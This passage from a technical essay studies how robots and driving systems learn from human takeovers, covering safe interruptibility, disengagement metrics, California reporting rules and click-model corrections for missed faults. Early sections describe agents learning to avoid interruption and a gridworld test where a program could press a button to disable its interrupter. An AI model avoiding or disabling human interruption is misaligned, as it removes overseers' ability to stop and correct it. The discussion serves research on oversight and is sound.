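This has the same form as Liu and colleagues' formula for a human-robot team. A learning method is safely interruptible if the policy $\pi$ it learns under these conditions approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted the robot again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, states that the aim is for the robot to neither seek nor avoid interruption.

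A two-state example shows what goes wrong otherwise. In state 1, the robot can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2 it can earn 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, earning 1 at every step is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$, and staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions strike at least half the time in state 2, the better route is worth at most

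$$1+0.5\times0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{1-0.5}=1.75,$$

even if no interruption ever follows the first. A robot that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in state 1. It is never interrupted again, and it gives up 0.2 in value at every step compared with the best uninterrupted policy.

Whether a robot learns to avoid takeovers depends on how its learning method updates its scores. Q-learning, an off-policy method, values the next state by the best action available there, even if the robot was forced to take a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as interruptions leave the robot enough chances to explore. Sarsa, an on-policy method, uses the action that actually came next, so forced actions lower the scores of the states that lead to them. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by replacing the forced action in the update with one drawn from the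 robot's own policy.

RLIF also uses an off-policy method, yet it learns to avoid takeovers because it puts the interruption into the reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the engineer has already written a correct reward for the task, so the robot doesn't need to learn anything from an interruption. RLIF has no task reward, so it would learn nothing if takeovers left its policy unchanged.

An engineer can introduce this kind of bias without meaning to. Pronovost and colleagues trained a lander with RIFT and no penalty for takeovers, which should have left it at its prior policy. When the software treated a takeover as the true end of the run, the lander learned to avoid takeovers anyway, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the run there removed everything the craft could have earned afterward. Their remedy was to stop recording but still count the estimated value of the next state:

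$$\text{target after a takeover}=-1+\gamma V(s') \quad\text{instead of}\quad -1.$$

With this change, the only penalty for a takeover is the one the engineer chose. The change also keeps the geometry valid, because takeovers that end runs would alter the visitation distribution.

The two aims can coexist if the cause of a takeover is known. A robot should learn from an operator who stops it for scraping the board, but not from one who stops it because of rain or a lunch break. If the log records both simply as takeovers, the robot would learn to avoid places where it rains. A second button for stops unrelated to the robot's behavior would distinguish the two kinds, but operators would have to make one more decision under time pressure.

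A robot rewarded for a low takeover rate can lower it by behaving well or by preventing the operator from acting. *Parenting* (2019) tested the second possibility in a small grid, where a program had to reach a goal by passing a cell that interrupted it half the time by freezing it. Pressing a button removed this threat, and a program rewarded only for speed would learn to press it. The program in the test learned from simulated parental judgments, which never favored clips of it avoiding interruption. After 50 queries, it didn't press the button in any of 100 trials. The robots in the takeover experiments had no such button, so those experiments didn't test this risk.

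### When avoiding takeovers is enough

Defenders of takeover penalties can answer that the lander's operator gave unusually little information. A person watching a craft hover would get impatient and stop it. The person supervising Luo and colleagues' real arm presumably did the same when it stalled, and the arm learned to insert the peg reliably. Teegavarapu and colleagues' finding that people respond to stalled progress supports this reply, because hovering doesn't avoid takeovers if the operator steps in when the craft stalls.

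Luo and colleagues' simulations also show that the quality of the takeovers matters, and that good ones can be enough to teach a robot to behave well. In a six-by-six grid where the simulated operator objected to poor moves, RLIF recovered the best route from start to goal without seeing the task's rewards, although the values it learned differed from the true ones. On their three larger tasks, RLIF did better with takeovers based on value than with random ones.

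The reply is weaker for safety drivers and others told to stop only dangerous behavior. In those cases, an engineer can add a reward for finishing the task. With the values that Zhang and colleagues used in GAINS, 10 for success and −1 for a takeover, an attempt that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends in a takeover has an expected return of 4.5 before discounting, compared with 0 for hovering. A good prior helps for a similar reason, as RIFT's results show. Both remedies add information about the task that takeovers alone didn't provide. But a reward for inserting a gear doesn't penalize excessive force, and neither does a prior trained on demonstrations by people who couldn't feel it.

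A test with human operators could settle much of this, and Luo and colleagues' peg task would suit it because training took only 20 minutes. Ten operators could each supervise RLIF, RLIF with a task reward, and RIFT, all starting from the same policy. Each would do so once with instructions to stop only likely damage and once with instructions to stop anything inefficient. That makes 60 training runs and about 20 hours of robot time. A force sensor would record hard presses without showing them to the operators, and in some additional runs a researcher would order stops for reasons unrelated to the robot. The researchers would then measure each policy without supervision, before and after training:

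| Problem | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too little information | Under the damage-only instructions, RLIF's takeovers fall but its success doesn't rise |
| Drift toward missed faults | Hard presses become more common than before training |
| Excessive caution | Unrelated stops make the arm slower or keep it away from the hole |

If RIFT and the task reward worked equally well under both instructions, the defenders would be right about the lack of information. Hard presses would be the more demanding measure, because an arm could insert every peg without causing a takeover and still press harder after training than before.

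## Disengagements as a training and evaluation signal in driving

Driving has the longest record of treating uninterrupted operation as success. Developers of self-driving cars have measured progress by how far a car travels, on average, before a disengagement, which is a switch from automated to human control. If a car covers 10,000 miles without one, all of those miles count in its favor, whatever the test driver was doing or thinking.

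### Why test drivers take over

Some disengagements are planned: for example, a driver ends the test at the depot, or engineers trigger a fault to see how the car and driver respond. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists these fault-injection tests separately from disengagements that the car or the test operator starts. Others are precautionary, as when a driver takes the wheel near a school although the car has done nothing wrong. The rest follow a real failure, which either the software or the driver notices first.

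If the software detects a failure first, the driver only has to respond to an alarm. Google's test drivers did so in 0.84 seconds on average in the company's early tests, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. California's reports for 2015–2017 also give reaction time from the moment the car alerted the driver. The detection probability depends on how often drivers notice failures that the software misses, which these reaction times don't measure.

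The two kinds of failure can also change at different rates. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a finding that automatic disengagements became rarer while manual ones stayed frequent, and attributes this to a lack of trust in the technology. Drivers may be too cautious, but they may also be dealing with failures that the software still can't detect.

### A safer car with a worse figure

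Suppose two companies each test a car for 100,000 miles. Car A has 1 dangerous fault per 1,000 miles on city streets and 0.1 on freeways. Car B has twice as many on both. Car A drives mostly in the city, and its drivers have instructions to take over whenever they feel unsure. Car B drives mostly on freeways, and its drivers have instructions to give it a chance to recover. (All the numbers are invented.)

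| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| City miles | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Freeway miles | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Dangerous faults | 82 | 56 |
| Faults the driver stops | 74 | 28 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 126 | 12 |
| Miles per disengagement | 500 | 2,500 |

Car B's figure is five times better than car A's, although car B is twice as dangerous on any given road and its drivers missed 28 faults, while car A's drivers missed 8.

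Without the precautionary takeovers, car B would still have more miles per disengagement than car A, about 3,570 to 1,350. Even if both sets of drivers had stopped every fault, car B would lead by 1,790 miles to 1,220, because it drove easier routes. On car A's routes, car B would have had 164 faults. Weather can distort the figure in the same way, since a company can improve its average by not driving in the rain.

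### A sidewalk robot that learned from disengagements

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used disengagements to train a small wheeled robot to drive along sidewalks. They reasoned that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will have learned its task, even if nobody has defined the task.

A person followed the robot with a remote control and switched off its autonomy when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched autonomy on again. Every half meter, the robot saved a camera image, its steering command and whether autonomy was on. In six hours it covered 17.4 km and recorded 34,800 data points. There were 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 meters.

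From this data, a neural network learned to predict the consequences of a plan. It takes the current image $o_t$ and the next $H$ steering commands, and outputs the probability of being disengaged at each step:

$$f_\theta(o_t,\,a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1})\;\rightarrow\;\hat d_t,\dots,\hat d_{t+H-1}.$$

A step under autonomous control has the label 0, and a disengaged step has the label 1. Because disengagements are rare in most driving data, Kahn and colleagues drew half of each training batch from sequences that ended in a disengagement. They filled the remaining steps of those sequences with random actions and labeled those steps as disengaged. A plan that fails early therefore gets more 1s than a plan that fails late.

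The robot then looks for the plan with the lowest cost,

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big(\hat d_{t+h}+\alpha\,\|a_{t+h}-g\|^2\Big),$$

where $g$ is the direction it should take at a junction and $\alpha$ is the weight on following it. The test routes had no junctions, so the researchers set $\alpha=0$. Suppose that driving straight toward a parked bicycle gives predictions of 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and steering around it gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The costs are 2.1 and 0.6, so the robot carries out the first step of the second plan and then plans again.

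On 2.3 km of sidewalk that the robot had never seen, LaND drove it an average of 87.5 meters before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 meters for behavior cloning and 2.0 meters for an earlier reinforcement learning method for driving. A third of LaND's runs went beyond 50 meters, and one went beyond 400. No run by the other two methods reached 50 meters.

All three methods learned from the same data, which the robot had collected under several policies, including the two baselines. Behavior cloning left out the last 2 meters before each disengagement and copied the rest, much as Sirius does. LaND's large advantage suggests that predicting which actions lead to takeovers works better than copying the ones that don't, at least when much of the data comes from poor policies. The other baseline used a reward of −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, as RLIF later did. Its failure is weaker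 evidence, because Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild the method from other people's code and couldn't reproduce all its original conditions.

They also drove LaND over 1.3 km of new sidewalk, trained it on the resulting data, and tested it again on the same sidewalk. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 meters, which corresponds to a drop from about 13 disengagements to 6.

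HACO's car learned to stay parked, but LaND's robot couldn't because the network controlled only its steering. However, the researchers also used disengagements to evaluate the robot, so if the person following it didn't mind some weaving, this didn't count against it in training or testing. Kahn and colleagues list the constant monitoring as a limitation and suggest that a robot could learn when to ask to be monitored.

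### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report disengagements. The rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered cases where the technology failed or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each disengagement, companies had to give the type of road, the circumstances and who started it. They also reported how many miles each car drove autonomously each month.

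Companies reported the type of road for disengagements but not for miles driven, so nobody could calculate a separate rate for city streets. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points this out and adds that a test of a new component will produce a different rate from a test of a finished system. The lowest rate any company reported for 2019 was 76 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles.

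Other researchers objected to using the reports to measure safety at all. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that without data on where and when the cars drove, the reports often can't be used to compare a system's safety with that of other systems or human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) adds that drivers' ability to supervise the car changes in complex ways as the car improves. It calls the disengagement rate a potentially dangerous measure of safety, partly because it rewards companies for improving the rate instead of the car.

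The reports also left out a lot of driving. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists private roads, other states, simulation and driver-assistance systems below a certain level of automation among the exclusions. Companies didn't have to report disengagements once they moved from a testing permit to a deployment permit, so some of the most mature operations dropped out of the data.

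The department wrote that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people outside the industry used them to judge companies anyway. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro, a partner in Uber's planned robotaxi service, fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's system may have gotten worse, or the company may have moved to harder routes or told its drivers to be more careful.

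### What replaced them in 2026

California ended disengagement reporting when it updated its rules on April 28, 2026 (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Companies had opposed expanding the old reports, arguing that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons and that other events are more closely related to safety. The California DMV accepted this argument in its *Final Statement of Reasons* and wrote that the old rule had required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The text of the old rule was narrower, so companies may have reported more than it required or interpreted it in different ways.

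The new requirements appear in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Most of the new reports are monthly, and filing became mandatory 120 days after the rules took effect.

| Event | What companies must report | Does it require a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Yes |
| Immobilization | A driverless car gets stuck | No |
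| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 m/s, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | No |
| Crash | Any crash in California that federal rules require the company to report | No |

Companies also report their miles, and police can issue notices when a car appears to break traffic law. Hard braking is a useful addition because the car can record it even if the driver wasn't paying attention. But if the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, there is no hard braking to record.

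In the two-car example, the new rules would remove the precautionary takeovers but wouldn't reveal the faults that drivers missed, and car B would still benefit from its easier routes. Failure reports now include coordinates, but companies still report miles as totals for each vehicle, separated only by permit type.

The new definition of a failure also leaves room for judgment. Suppose the software works as designed but pulls out into too small a gap in traffic, and the driver brakes. The old rule clearly covered this, because safety required the takeover. Under the new one, a company could report it as degraded performance or decide that nothing malfunctioned.

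### How companies use takeovers

The best-documented use of takeovers is finding and fixing faults. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, simulates what would have happened after each disengagement if the driver had not intervened. If the simulation shows a way to improve the car, engineers use it to develop and test the change. They also add the event to a library of scenarios for testing future software. This doesn't imply that Waymo trains its cars to avoid takeovers, as LaND does, or that it treats uninterrupted miles as approved.

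*Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes an Nvidia application that asks test staff for the reason for each disengagement and how comfortable the ride was. They can't switch autonomous mode back on until they submit the survey. The answers could help engineers separate precautionary takeovers from failures. But the survey makes each takeover more work, so drivers might tolerate more minor faults to avoid filling it out. The paper doesn't test whether they do.

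Researchers have also trained driving policies directly on takeovers. *TakeAD* (2025) starts with a policy trained by imitation and has it copy an expert's actions after disengagements. A second stage, direct preference optimization, trains the policy to favor the expert's behavior over the alternatives in those situations. The method learns from what the expert did after taking over, so it doesn't have to treat uninterrupted driving as approved.

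Takeovers by car owners are harder to interpret than takeovers by employed test drivers. Tesla and comma.ai, for example, sell driver-assistance systems that customers supervise in their own cars. A customer may take over because they are late, want a different lane or have a nervous passenger. A test driver follows company instructions and may have to explain each takeover. Suppose one stretch of driving in 1,000 contains a dangerous fault, and both kinds of driver stop 80% of those faults. If test drivers take over needlessly in one good stretch in 1,000 and owners do so in one in 100, then 44% of test drivers' takeovers indicate a fault, compared with only 7% of owners'. A company that labeled the seconds before every owner's takeover as bad driving would then be mislabeling good driving in most cases.

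Owners' inaction is ambiguous too, especially if they bought the system so that they could pay less attention.

Remote assistance is different because the car often initiates it. California's rules define a remote assistant as someone who can advise a car or give it a new goal but doesn't drive it. Companies that want to operate without a driver have to describe what triggers this assistance and how quickly it comes. As in other robot-gated supervision, the lack of a request for help isn't evidence of human approval.

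### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A takeover prevents the engineer from seeing what the car would have done next. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover, which helps separate necessary takeovers from precautionary ones.

Suppose one dangerous fault in 20 leads to a collision if nobody intervenes, and precautionary takeovers prevent no collisions. For the two cars in the earlier example, an accurate simulation would predict 3.7 collisions from the 74 faults that car A's drivers stopped, and 1.4 from the 28 that car B's drivers stopped. The faults that the drivers missed would cause, on average, 0.4 real collisions for car A and 1.4 for car B. Adding the simulated and real collisions gives 4.1 for car A and 2.8 for car B.

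These totals are one twentieth of all the faults, including those the drivers missed. Each fault leads to either a simulated outcome or a real one, so the drivers' attention and caution no longer affect the result. This is much better than counting disengagements. Car A still looks worse because it drove harder routes, so a fair comparison would also have to separate city and freeway miles.

The method depends on the simulation being right. To predict a collision, it has to predict how the pedestrian or the other driver would have reacted, and Waymo acknowledges that future models may give different results for the same event. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company uses closed-course tests to check its assumptions, and says that neither simulation nor real driving alone is enough to decide whether a car is ready.

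A company that runs its own simulator also has an interest in what the simulator predicts. California's new rules require companies to report system failures even when their simulations predict that the failures would have ended harmlessly.

Simulated collisions could also improve training. LaND treats every disengagement the same, but engineers could replay each one in simulation and give a larger penalty to those that prevented a crash. They would still need the driver's explanation for the others, because a car that cuts off a cyclist has driven badly even if the simulation predicts no collision.

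### Early warning when crashes are rare

Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, but they are also an imperfect measure. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that federal crash reports can be incomplete or duplicated and don't account for how much each company drives. A study of 7.14 million Waymo miles with no human driver compared crashes per mile with human benchmarks. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, but the comparison still depends on matching the roads and conditions, and on data from the company itself. Crash rates from supervised tests reflect the car and its driver together, so an excellent test driver can keep the rate low even when the car drives badly.

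The main difficulty is that severe crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a probability of

$$e^{-M/100}$$

of getting through $M$ million miles without one. That probability falls to 5% only at 300 million miles, so a company would need about that many without a fatal crash to show convincingly that its cars are at least as safe. All the test cars in California together drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

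The best argument for counting disengagements is that they happen far more often than fatal crashes. At the lowest rate reported for 2019, a company would expect about 15 disengagements in 200,000 miles. If a software update doubled the rate, it would expect about 30, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. Doubling the rate of fatal crashes would raise the expected number over the same distance from 0.002 to 0.004, which nobody could detect. A company that counts disengagements could therefore catch a bad update before anyone was hurt, and its engineers could examine the specific situation in which each one occurred.

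Most of the objections concern comparisons between companies. Within one company, engineers can keep the routes and takeover instructions the same. They can also randomly assign each car the old or new software each day, without telling the drivers which, so that differences in weather and in drivers' tolerance and attention average out.

The argument requires disengagements to be related to crashes, and there is little evidence that they are. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes an earlier study as highlighting disengagements as possible indicators of future accidents, but the strong correlation it reports is between accidents and autonomous miles. Cars that drive more would have more accidents even if disengagements did not predict them. A better test would check whether software versions with more disengagements on the same routes also have more collisions, both real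 and simulated. Even then, a randomized comparison could favor the less safe version if drivers had more trouble seeing its faults.

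## What search and recommendation systems learned about inaction

Search engines and recommendation systems learn from clicks, but people click on only a few of the items on offer and never look at most of the others. Someone who searches for a gear supplier and clicks the third of ten results may have read the first two and rejected them, but probably never looked at the ninth. An unclicked result may therefore be a good one that nobody saw. Takeover logs have the same problem, except that a takeover records an objection rather than approval, so a stretch without one may contain a fault that nobody saw.

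### Where people look on a results page

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked students' eyes as the students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The first phase produced usable recordings from 29 people. In a second phase with 16 people, software either left the results in their normal order, swapped the top two or reversed the whole list. None of the participants suspected that the results had been altered. Separate judges then ranked the results by how promising they looked.

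Participants looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They mostly read from the top down and saw little below the result they clicked. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second in 83% of cases, the fourth in 48% and the sixth in 9%. Counting every unclicked result as a rejection would usually be wrong for the sixth, because participants had rarely looked at it.

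Position also affected people's choices among results they had seen. When the judges preferred the second result and Google's order was unchanged, participants clicked the first result alone five times and the second alone twice. With the top two swapped, the counts were ten and seven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people trusted the search engine's order over their own reading. People also judged results against the rest of the list. When the list was reversed, they clicked less often, and the results they clicked were less relevant on average.

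Comparisons between results were more reliable. If someone clicks the fifth result after skipping the fourth, they probably saw both and preferred the fifth. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule works because the click is evidence that the person looked at the results above it. A takeover provides similar but weaker evidence. An operator who takes over at 5:42 was watching then and probably a little earlier, unless the fault itself made them look up. The operator is therefore more likely to have seen the robot's behavior at 5:35 than its behavior midway through a long quiet stretch.

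### Looking and liking

The examination model expresses this as a product. A person clicks a result only if they look at it and find it relevant:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{examined}\mid\text{position})\times P(\text{relevant}).$$

If operators never take over needlessly, the takeover rate is the fault rate times the probability of detection, just as the click rate is relevance times the probability of examination. Suppose operators take over in 2% of the stretches in which the arm lowers a gear. The log can't show whether the arm makes a mistake 2.5% of the time under an operator who catches 80% of mistakes, or 8% of the time under one who catches 25%.

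Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, make the same point about clicks, and add that the leading methods give a single best estimate with no measure of confidence. Their method instead estimates a distribution for each quantity. They concede that training could in theory shrink each distribution to a point, so they treat the distributions as a rough guide to uncertainty.

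### Three ways to discount an unclicked item

The simplest response is to treat inaction as a weak negative. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, developed this approach and used it to recommend television shows. Let $y$ be 1 if a person used an item and 0 if not, and let $\hat y$ be the predicted preference. Training minimizes

$$\sum c\,(y-\hat y)^2,$$

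where the confidence $c$ is higher for items the person used than for the rest.

EIL could use the same discount. If each quiet step counts $w$ times as much as a step before a takeover, EIL learns that a mistake is bad when the operator catches it more than $w/(1+w)$ of the time. This threshold is one half when $w=1$ and one fifth when $w=0.25$. But at $w=0.25$, EIL would also reject any good behavior that operators needlessly interrupt more than a fifth of the time. A uniform discount also gives quiet steps the same weight whether the operator is supervising closely or watching television.

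Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, instead estimate whether each person saw each item. In a simplified yes-or-no version of their model, let $\mu$ be the chance that the person saw the item and $r$ the chance that they would click it if they did. Then

$$P(\text{saw it}\mid\text{no click})=\frac{\mu(1-r)}{\mu(1-r)+(1-\mu)}.$$

Suppose a person has a 50% chance of seeing an item ($\mu=0.5$). If they didn't choose it, the probability that they saw it is 47% for an item they would probably dislike ($r=0.1$) and 9% for one they would probably like ($r=0.9$). Training alternates between estimating what people saw and what they like, and gives less weight to items they probably missed. If a listener has played only songs by Radiohead and Interpol, the software treats the Radiohead songs they haven't played as ones they probably haven't come across.

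The gains were small when Liang and colleagues compared their method with Hu and colleagues' on songs, bookmarked papers, clicks on papers and visits to places. By a standard measure, the share of held-out items that appeared in the top 20 recommendations was 13.9% with Liang's method and 12.8% with Hu's for bookmarks, but 11.8% and 12.2% for places. Using the papers' topics to help estimate what each person had come across raised Liang's figure for bookmarks to 14.4%.

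This method could reinforce its own mistakes when applied to takeovers. If the software already rates a motion as faulty and the operator does nothing, it estimates that the operator probably wasn't looking. If it rates a hard press as acceptable, it treats the operator's inaction as informed acceptance. Independent evidence of what the operator saw, such as a gaze recording, would serve the same purpose as paper topics did for Liang and colleagues.

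The third response leaves unclicked items unlabeled and gives more weight to clicks that were unlikely to happen. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, divide each click by the probability that the person examined that position, which statisticians call its propensity. Suppose 100 people would find the tenth result relevant, but only 10% look that far down. Ten of them click. Each click counts ten times, which restores the total of 100. In general, a relevant result contributes with probability $q$ and weight $1/q$, so its expected contribution is

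$$q\times\frac1q=1.$$

This works only if $q$ is above zero for every relevant result.

To estimate the propensities, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result with one at a random position among the first 21. Since the result stayed the same, any fall in its click rate reflected the lower position. They ran these swaps for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles, then trained a new ranking on 21 days of ordinary clicks. The new ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned one in a live test.

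In the simulations, weighted training with more data performed nearly as well as training on complete human labels, while unweighted training barely improved. Unweighted training did better only on small data sets, where a few heavily weighted clicks could distort the weighted result. Capping the weights reduced this distortion but introduced some bias.

### Where the corrections fail

Results on a large commercial search engine were less encouraging. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested the standard corrections on data from the Chinese search company Baidu's release of more than 1.2 billion search sessions. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not reliably produce rankings that experts preferred, even though people clearly paid more attention to the top of the page.

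Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, found a likely reason in the same data. Among sessions with any clicks, about two thirds had one click and a third had two. Many results were relevant, but people stopped once they had what they needed. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the top ten results matched human judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1:

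| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Matching words, with no learning from clicks | 0.477 |
| Clicks without correction | 0.495 |
| Clicks weighted by position | 0.493 |
| Unclicked results that people probably saw count as stronger rejections | 0.409 |
| Clicks weighted by position and by the session's chance of a click | 0.502 |

The worst method was based on the plausible assumption that someone who saw an item and did nothing had probably rejected it. It did worse than ignoring clicks altogether. That should worry anyone who plans to label every period without intervention as approved if a gaze tracker shows that the operator was looking, and to discard the rest. An operator can watch a fault and leave it alone for reasons other than approval, just as a searcher can see a relevant result and not need it.

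Another difficulty is separating examination from relevance. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyzed a common type of model that adds a score for position to a score for relevance. If a result only appears in second place, adding 3 to the score for second place and subtracting 3 from the result's relevance leaves every prediction unchanged. The model can separate the two scores only if the same result, or a similar one, also appears in another position.

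Similarly, if the arm inserts gears in front of one camera and carries them in front of another, a low takeover rate for insertion could mean that the arm inserts gears well or that the first camera has a poor view. Switching the cameras for some runs would help separate these explanations.

Hager and colleagues also examined the finding that training on clicks can work less well when the clicks come from a better search engine. They proved that the ranking that produced the clicks does no harm if the model describes users perfectly and the effects of position and relevance can be separated in the data. If the model is wrong, a ranking that consistently puts certain results in certain places can amplify its errors.

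*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (Oosterhuis, 2022) gives three reasons why methods with proofs of unbiasedness are rarely unbiased in practice: the model of user behavior is wrong, the propensities are inaccurate, and engineers cap the weights. More recent work on recommendations, including *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), still describes accurate propensities as critical.

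### Weighting takeovers

Suppose a log has 1,000 stretches and 20 takeovers, all of them for real faults, and the detection probability is 0.4. The estimated number of faulty stretches is

$$\frac{20}{0.4}=50,$$

so 30 of the 980 unchallenged stretches contain a fault. This doesn't identify which 30. It also varies by chance, because an operator who catches each of 50 faults with probability 0.4 will often catch 17 or 23, which would give estimates of 42 or 58.

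An average detection probability can hide large differences between faults. Suppose the operator took over ten times for jammed gears, which are easy to see, and ten times for scrapes, which are not:

| | Jams | Scrapes |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10 | 10 |
| Detection probability | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Estimated faulty stretches | 12.5 | 40 |
| Estimated missed faults | 2.5 | 30 |
| Weight of each takeover | 1.25 | 4 |

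Training that counts takeovers equally treats jams and scrapes as equally common, although scrapes are more than three times as common. RLIF, which gives each takeover a reward of −1, would give jams an average reward of −0.8 and scrapes −0.25. If the reward for each takeover is $-1/d$ instead, where $d$ is the probability of detecting that fault, both average −1. An engineer who considers jams more serious can then penalize them more for that reason, rather than because they are easier to see.

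The correction matters more for EIL, which would otherwise learn that scraping is acceptable because three in four scrapes pass without a takeover. With the weights, the ten takeovers for scraping count as 40 bad examples against 30 that the software wrongly labels good enough, so EIL learns to avoid scraping. For a single mistake that the score can fit freely, the correction works at any detection probability $d$ above zero, because the weighted takeovers add up to one per mistake and the missed ones to $1-d$.

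The engineer only has to classify the faults that led to takeovers, not find the missed ones. But a very low detection probability makes the result unstable. At a probability of 0.02, one takeover counts as 50 faults, so a single needless takeover could teach the robot to avoid a good motion.

In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, overestimating small propensities did little harm, but underestimating them could make the ranking worse. Suppose an engineer knows only that the probability of detecting some fault is between 0.05 and 0.2. The higher value gives safer training weights, but the lower value is the cautious choice when deciding whether the robot can work unsupervised, because ten takeovers would then imply 200 faults instead of 50. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes another approach, which sets bounds on the propensities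 and trains against the worst values within them.

### Estimating the detection probability

Search engineers can measure how much attention each position gets relative to the others by moving results around. These relative values are enough for ranking, because doubling all of them doesn't change which ranking comes out best. But a robot engineer needs the absolute probability of detection to count missed faults.

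One way to estimate the probability that the operator detects a fault is to have a second person review the recordings without knowing when the operator took over. The clips would have to end before each takeover, because otherwise the reviewer could copy the operator's judgment. Suppose the operator stopped 20 faults and the reviewer flags 25, including 10 of those 20. The operator caught 10 of the reviewer's 25, so the estimated detection probability is 0.4.

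The estimate assumes that the two people miss faults independently. If the log also contains 20 hard presses that neither can see on video, the operator caught 20 of 70 faults, a rate of 0.29, but the estimate is still 0.4. A reviewer with access to force readings would reduce this error.

The reviewer could also be a machine. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a language model labelled the relevance of about 2.6 million pairs of searches and documents. The faster labelling methods took six to eight hours on eight processors. Ranking models trained on these labels did better on less common searches, while those trained on clicks did better on common ones and made more use of signs of a document's authority and quality. Combining the two worked best. A model reviewing robot video might likewise catch different faults from the operator,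 and could check every stretch of the video.

Random audits require fewer assumptions. Suppose an inspector examines 200 of the 980 unchallenged stretches, using slow-motion video and all the sensor data, and finds faults in six. Scaling up gives about 29 missed faults and a detection probability of $20/(20+29)$, or 0.41. The standard error is about 10 missed faults, so values from 0.33 to 0.51 are plausible. The sample has to be random, because an inspector who picks suspicious stretches will overestimate the number of missed faults. Audits estimate that number directly, so they remain useful when nobody trusts the model of the operator.

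Planted faults are the best option for rare faults, since an audit of 200 stretches might not contain any. An engineer can also use them to test attention and to estimate a separate detection probability for each kind of fault. The same recorded scrape could be planted in different camera views, much as Joachims and colleagues moved the same search result to different positions.

Engineers should estimate the probability separately for each operator where the data allow it, whichever method they use. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) points out that searchers differ in how they examine results, and that corrections that don't account for these differences leave some of the bias in place.

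### Where the analogy breaks

A takeover changes what happens next, unlike a click, which leaves the other results on the page unchanged. If the operator stops a jam that would have ended with a dropped gear, the log contains one fault instead of two. Drops will then look rarer than they would be without supervision, and correcting for the operator's attention can't recover the missing ones.

Takeovers also shorten the faults they stop. Suppose a caught fault lasts 15 steps and a missed one lasts 150. In the example with 20 caught faults and 30 missed ones, the caught faults cover 300 steps and the missed ones 4,500. The operator stopped 40% of the faults, but the steps before takeovers make up only about 6% of the faulty steps. Weighting those steps by 2.5 gives the right number of faults but accounts for only 750 of the 4,800 faulty steps. This could be a serious error for a robot that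 learns from individual steps.

Attention is also harder to separate from behavior than it is in search. A search engine chooses a result's position and can change it without changing the result. A robot's own motion affects where the operator looks, and people watch less closely when the robot seldom fails. Allowing for needless takeovers, with probability $f$ on a good stretch, the takeover rate at fault rate $p$ is

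$$f+(d-f)\,p.$$

If $d$ and $f$ are constant, the graph of this rate against $p$ is a straight line, and an engineer can calculate the fault rate from the takeover rate. Oosterhuis proved that inverse-weighting corrections can be unbiased only when click rates have the same straight-line relationship to relevance. If $d$ falls as the robot improves, as in the earlier example of an operator who becomes less attentive, the graph is no longer straight and the correction fails. Engineers therefore need to remeasure the detection probability after each round of training.

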